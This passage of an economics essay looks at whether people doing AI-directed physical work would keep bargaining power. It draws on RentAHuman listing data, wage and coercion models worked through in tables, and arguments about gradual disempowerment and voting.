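People own the warehouse and platform businesses and use software to manage the workers. RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. It searches for people by location, skill and price, gives one of them a task and pays in cryptocurrency, according to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*. The Decoder's *A new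 platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists early offers, including $100 to hold up a sign in public and $5 for photographs, and describes the site as probably a gimmick.

| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February | over 81,000 | People the site said had registered |
| February | about 80 | Active AI agents |
| 20 February | 303 | Public listings |
| 20 February | 12,049 | "Total bounties" on the homepage |
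| 31 May | 779 | Task listings that a researcher found |
| Early December | over 787,000 | Profiles the site advertised |

The first two figures come from The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. The two figures for 20 February differ so much because one listing can offer places to many people, as *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) explains. None of the six figures measures completed work. Qazinform reported that some jobs attracted several applicants but nobody completed them, and that people still seemed to be setting up many of the tasks that agents posted.

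*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that only 48.5 per cent of the 779 task listings asked for any physical action. About 37 per cent required photographs as proof, and 31 per cent required proof of identity. When an agent cannot visit the site to check the work, the worker has to supply the evidence that an Amazon scanner collects automatically.

In February there were about a thousand registered people for every active agent, which would make workers very easy to replace. But signing up takes almost no effort, and many people probably did so out of curiosity. The site shows that AI agents can hire people for errands, but it is weak evidence that they will direct a large workforce.

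### Robots in use and robots on stage

Robots limit what physical workers can demand only if employers can use the robots in their place. Amazon has installed more than 520,000 robotic drive units in its warehouses over about a decade, according to Cheon and Erickson. The units bring shelves to the workers, which has replaced much of the walking. Workers in the study still took items off the shelves or put them on, while software measured their pace. The number of robots therefore does not show how many workers they replaced.

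Demonstrations are a worse guide. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a year of research inside a robotics laboratory, where a humanoid robot failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. Its one success became a second of film in a promotional video. At a conference, another humanoid hugged a speaker while a hidden operator controlled its movements. Repairs in the laboratory often took several days to two weeks. Experimental robots break down more than commercial ones, so this account cannot show how reliable working robots are, but it gives good reason to discount the videos.

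Driverless cars now run on public roads, but people still do some of the work. According to Just Tech, the chief safety officer of Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, told the US Senate in 2026 that operators in the Philippines help its cars in situations the cars cannot resolve. These operators do part of what a local driver used to do, but they cannot vote in the country where the cars run.

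## Would people doing physical work for AI systems be as weak?

Remote operators for driverless cars and pickers in automated warehouses do the parts of a job that machines cannot yet do. If AI systems take over mental work before robots can take over physical work, much of the remaining work could be like this. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a stage in which AI systems direct human workers throughout the physical economy. They think robots will come later because data about physical tasks are expensive to collect and factories take a long time to build.

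At this stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them as they worked. The system could also redesign a factory's methods, or coordinate thousands of people on one project and change the plan as the work progressed. Davidson and Hadshar guess that these changes could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the increase | Factor | Basis |
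|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 | A guess at how many people would leave mental work |
| Together | about 10 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

They call their note rough, and multiplying the factors probably counts some gains twice, since a firm counts as well run partly because its staff work productively. The third factor also differs from the others because it adds workers without making anyone more productive. That increase is plausible for the United States. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put about 30 per cent of American workers in physical jobs, so fewer than half of the rest would have to switch to double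 that number.

Davidson and Hadshar say that wages for physical work might rise at this stage, though this is less clear if many more people seek such work. Pay might also become more equal, because workers who follow an AI system's instructions could more easily replace one another. They add that higher productivity might leave people with less freedom.

### Reliance on people as a check on power

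This stage matters to the argument about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI systems replace human participation. This loss needs no sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people now keep these institutions responsive both through deliberate acts, such as voting or striking, and because the institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government with these needs has reason to educate people and avoid provoking them too far.

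Using AI systems to direct human labour would remove only part of this dependence. Firms would still need people to do physical work, but AI systems could replace planners, officials and much of the police and army.

Kulveit and colleagues write that even the worst societies of the past relied on people, and that this reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. The history of slavery supports only a weak version of this claim. Planters relied on enslaved workers for generations, but governments responded to the planters. Governments' reliance on soldiers did more to help enslaved people. Those in Saint-Domingue won freedom when France needed troops, and Brazilian slavery collapsed soon after army officers asked to stop hunting runaways. If that pattern held, replacing soldiers and police with AI would weaken people more than replacing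 clerks.

Fernando Borretti's essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* raises a similar worry, based on the idea that power requires coordination as well as violence or work. Borretti expects people after AI to have the reverse of the medieval peasants' problem, because they will communicate easily but have no vital work to withdraw. They might still have jobs as fitness instructors or podcasters, but nothing important would stop if they all went on strike. He thinks office workers are safe today partly because lorry drivers and dockers can still shut down a country. In France, services make up about 80 per cent of the economy, but strikes in the rest of the economy can paralyse the country. He admits that this claim is hard to test.

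By this formula, people in AI-directed jobs would be in a stronger position than his podcasters, because they would do vital work and carry phones. Their power would then depend on whether they could use those phones to organise. Borretti doubts they could, because cheap AI could watch each person as well as a highly capable intelligence analyst would.

### Why scarce hands could be well paid

The best argument for optimism is that physical work becomes more valuable when mental work is cheap. An excellent building plan is worth little until somebody builds it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), a short preprint, works through a case in which output is the square root of the product of mental and physical work. If AI systems do all the mental work and that work grows a hundredfold, output grows tenfold. Workers still do all the physical work and keep half of output throughout,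 so their pay grows tenfold too.

Kording and Marinescu assume that mental and physical work are even harder to substitute for each other, and they include physical capital such as buildings and machines. In their model, once AI systems do all the mental work, adding more AI always raises wages, though by less and less. Their baseline figures imply that unlimited AI would eventually raise wages to about seven times their level when people had just lost the last of the mental work, though that starting level might be low. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) also finds that workers who complement AI gain throughout the transition, while the pay of those it can replace follows the price of AI.

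Higher productivity would also make strikes more damaging. If AI direction makes each worker six times as productive, the employer loses six times as much output for each day a worker is on strike. Employers might also have no unaffected workforce abroad to recruit from, because cognitive automation would affect other countries too.

These models assume that employers compete for workers. If only a few companies owned the AI systems that made people so productive, those companies might agree not to outbid one another, or might all follow the same system's advice on pay. The models also leave out government, so they cannot show whether valuable workers would have any say in the laws.

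### More workers than places

Displaced office workers would be the most obvious source of replacements. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, by Körding and Marinescu, describes two opposing effects on wages. AI makes physical work more valuable (the scale effect), but it also pushes more people into physical jobs, where they must share a limited amount of equipment (the reallocation effect). In their baseline simulation, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads.

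That fall in wages is a possibility rather than a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose two of their baseline figures to illustrate a rise followed by a fall. When they assumed that the amount of AI doubled every six months, wages rose throughout the automation phase and then levelled off.

The field example shows why equipment matters so much. Two landlords have 20 places between them, and a worker can earn 2 elsewhere. The table applies Davidson and Hadshar's factors to this example by doubling the number of workers and making each place six times as productive.

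| Workers | Places | Output per filled place | Harvest | Wage | Landlords' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 10 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| 24 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 2 | 160 |
| 24 | 40 | 10 | 240 | 10 | 0 |
| 24 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 2 | 1,160 |
| 24 | 40 | 60 | 1,440 | 60 | 0 |

The first row is the earlier case of two landlords. Adding 12 workers leaves four without places, which cuts the wage from 10 to 2. Doubling the places to 40 restores the wage to 10. The fourth row is the AI case, in which the harvest is ten times its original size but the wage has fallen by four-fifths. Higher productivity does not raise these workers' wage until there are more places than workers.

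The landlords have little reason to add that many places. Each new one earns them 58 while there are more workers than places, but if they went past 24, they would have to bid against each other for workers until they earned nothing. A newcomer or a government might build more. Actual wages would change more gradually than in this example, but Kording and Marinescu reach a similar conclusion and recommend investment in physical capital. Their formula implies that doubling physical capital would raise wages by about a third once all the mental work was automated.

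AI direction could also remove some of the protection that skill gives. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as the number of jobs. An experienced fitter is hard to replace partly because of what she knows, and a novice with good instructions from an AI would need to know less. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) cites research by Holm and Lorenz that found workers at all skill levels had less autonomy when AI gave the orders. But workers would still differ in dexterity and strength, and some jobs would still require a licence.

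The RentAHuman website gives a small sign of how many people might compete for simple tasks. In February 2026, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, its listings offered 12,049 places and had received 50,953 applications, at a median price of $25 per worker. Most of these tasks could be done from anywhere, so competition for local physical work could be weaker.

### Fewer jobs to leave for

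A medieval villein could leave for another farm, and a Mississippi sharecropper could move to Chicago. People who disliked AI-directed work might have fewer choices, because cognitive automation would have eliminated many other jobs. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) describes the point at which manual wages become high enough relative to mental ones that office workers seek manual jobs. It recommends taxing AI capital and subsidising manual labour once that happens.

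Many people would have savings or own a home, so they could hold out longer than Adam Smith's workmen. Government payments could help too, but their effect depends on who qualifies. Suppose the government gives everyone 5 units, whether or not they work in the field. A worker then compares 5 plus the wage with 5 plus the 2 available elsewhere, so landlords can still pay 2. The payment makes a strike easier to survive but does not raise the wage. If the government instead guarantees 5 only to people who don't work in the field, landlords must pay at least 5 to attract anyone.

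Either payment would depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which distributed most of the income from AI would gain economic leverage over its citizens.

### Organising under observation

Unlike most serfs and slaves, people in AI-directed jobs would have schooling and fast communications. Besides withdrawing their labour, they could boycott products, as Californian grape pickers persuaded shoppers to do.

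However, a phone that guides workers can also record them, and Amazon has already combined work software with anti-union campaigns. An AI system that replans a project in real time could work around a small strike. In the field with 24 workers and 20 places, four people can walk out without reducing the harvest. If eight leave, four places stay empty and the landlords lose 240 of their 1,200 units. A strike would therefore need wide support or, as with coal miners, strikers in a position the employer could not bypass.

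It is hard to say which side would gain more from better technology. Workers could use AI systems to plan and translate. But strikers need to trust one another before they act in public, and constant recording makes the early stages of organising dangerous.

### Cheaper coercion and the law

*Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu 2020) distinguishes coercion from punishment under a contract. An AI system that docks pay for a slow hour punishes the worker under the contract. Coercion makes refusing the contract worse for the worker, for instance through a legal penalty for quitting. Software that tracks people could make such penalties much easier to enforce, because the authorities would no longer need patrols to find those who left.

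In the model used earlier for serfs, employers use more coercion when it costs less. The table starts with the first case from that section, where a success is worth 7 to the employer and the worker's outside option is worth 2, and then halves the cost of coercion.

| Cost of coercion (η) | Coercion | Effort | Wage after success | Worker's payoff | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
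| 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 1.5 | −1.4 | 3.2 |
| A law prevents coercion | 0 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Halving the cost of coercion roughly doubles its use and halves the wage, although the worker tries slightly harder. A law that ended coercion would return the worker's payoff to the outside option.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that coercion is more viable in industries where workers do not have to invest in skills specific to one employer. AI instructions might make more industries like this, because a newcomer could be useful on the first day. Workers could therefore become easier to coerce as well as easier to replace.

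A ban on coercion works only if employers expect to lose more by breaking it than they gain. At the lower cost, coercion adds about 1.3 to the profit from each worker, so if courts punish one offence in ten, the fine has to exceed 13. Detection might improve, since the software that times workers also records unpaid hours and threats. But somebody independent of the employer would need access to those records, and the landowners who served as justices in England after the Black Death were not independent.

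The law would also have to identify the employer. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can hire somebody. Courts might hold the agent's owner responsible, but a worker may not know who that is. In the February data from RentAHuman, 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, and the site labelled the poster of each one "human". Making the website liable whenever it could not name a responsible person or company would solve much of this problem.

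### How long votes would last

The greatest difference from the earlier cases is that, in a democracy, people who moved from offices to AI-directed work would already have the vote, which serfs, enslaved people, braceros and Gulf migrants lacked at the start. They might be a majority of adults, and they could elect a government that taxed AI companies, banned penalties for quitting or built more places to work. Many would also own property and know how to use the courts.

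A majority can still lose the vote. Black people made up more than half of Mississippi's population when the state's 1890 constitution took the vote from most of them. A hostile white minority had weapons, wealth and control of the state, and the federal government did little to stop it. Future voters would start from a stronger position, but excluding them could be easier if AI-run machines replaced the police officers and soldiers who might refuse orders.

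People might also keep the right to vote while their votes mattered less. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI systems to write laws and explain what existing laws mean. In this speculative scenario, elections could continue while voters and their representatives understood less and less of what the government did.

Technology might also change too fast for elections to keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological change in a decade, while many institutions would still run on fixed schedules. At that speed, a government elected for four years would face 40 years of change before the next vote.

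Money could weaken the link between governments and voters too. In the field with 24 workers, 20 places and an output of 60 per place, wages take only 40 units of the 1,200-unit harvest. A 30 per cent tax would raise 12 units from the wages and 348 from the landlords. The government would depend almost entirely on the landlords for revenue, even though workers still brought in the whole harvest. Gulf rulers, who live on oil income, similarly depend little on their taxpayers.

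Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing the use of AI models before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. They compare the danger with British industrialisation between 1790 and 1830, when output per worker grew but wages stagnated because workers lacked bargaining power. A tax on AI could pay for schools and benefits, but the revenue would still come from AI, so the tax alone would not make the government depend on people again. The spending would therefore last only while voters could enforce it.

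Even so, democracy might not collapse soon. Borretti thinks institutional inertia is the most likely reason his fears might not come true. He notes that retired people have great political influence in rich countries even though the economy hardly needs their work. But he thinks a democracy that no longer needs its voters is fragile. Retired people today also still live among workers and soldiers whom the state does need.

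### A short wait for robots

Workers could use their position only until robots replaced them, and nobody knows how long that would take. In Bara's numerical example, computers take over mental work after about 11 years and physical work after about 92, so physical work still needs people for 81 years after mental work doesn't. The example assumes that computing power grows by 22 per cent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing available to run AI models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 81 years would shrink to 18. With improvements in efficiency included, the estimate rises to 25-fold a year, which would shrink the gap to five years.

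Those shorter figures are probably too low, because robots need motors, hands and factories as well as computing. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that once robots could build more robots, their number might double in about a year at first. Growing from one million to one billion takes ten doublings, or ten years at that pace. If the growth rate itself doubled after every three doublings, as they suggest, it would take five to six years.

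High wages could bring automation sooner. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* discusses "endogenous automation", in which well-paid human work gives companies a reason to automate it. Californian growers turned to machines when they lost the braceros. According to *Agent Manufacturing* (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that automation tends to target tasks that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), AI can eventually do all essential work, and wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a person.

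Workers might also help train the robots. RentAHuman's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, mentions tasks that collect data for AI and robotics companies. RentAHuman expects AI to create more human work, but recordings of people doing that work could help robots learn it. Sensors that workers wear to get real-time advice would produce the same kind of recordings.

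Pay could still rise for part of this period. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that near full automation, labour income depends on the share of tasks that still need people multiplied by how productive those people are. Labour income rises as long as productivity grows faster than the share shrinks. If the share halves in a year while productivity rises by half, labour income falls by a quarter. In the example that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages also grow at first, then collapse before machines can do everything.

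If robots were close to replacing the workers, employers would be more willing to grant a pay rise, but not a permanent share of profits. Suppose a strike would cost employers 100 and workers want a pay rise costing 20 a year. If robots are ten years away, the rise would cost 200 in total, and employers would do better to face the strike. If robots are two years away, it would cost 40, and they would do better to pay. But a permanent share of profits worth 20 a year would continue after the robots arrived and cost far more than the strike, so employers would resist it in either case.

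Workers close to being replaced might therefore find high wages easier to win than lasting rights. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise suggests they should prefer the rights, because promises of later payments would be worth little once they could no longer threaten to strike. English farm labourers lost their wartime minimum wage soon after the war, but their votes probably helped to restore wage regulation. Workers replaced by robots would also have to rely on their votes, but employers would no longer need their labour, as farmers still did at harvest.
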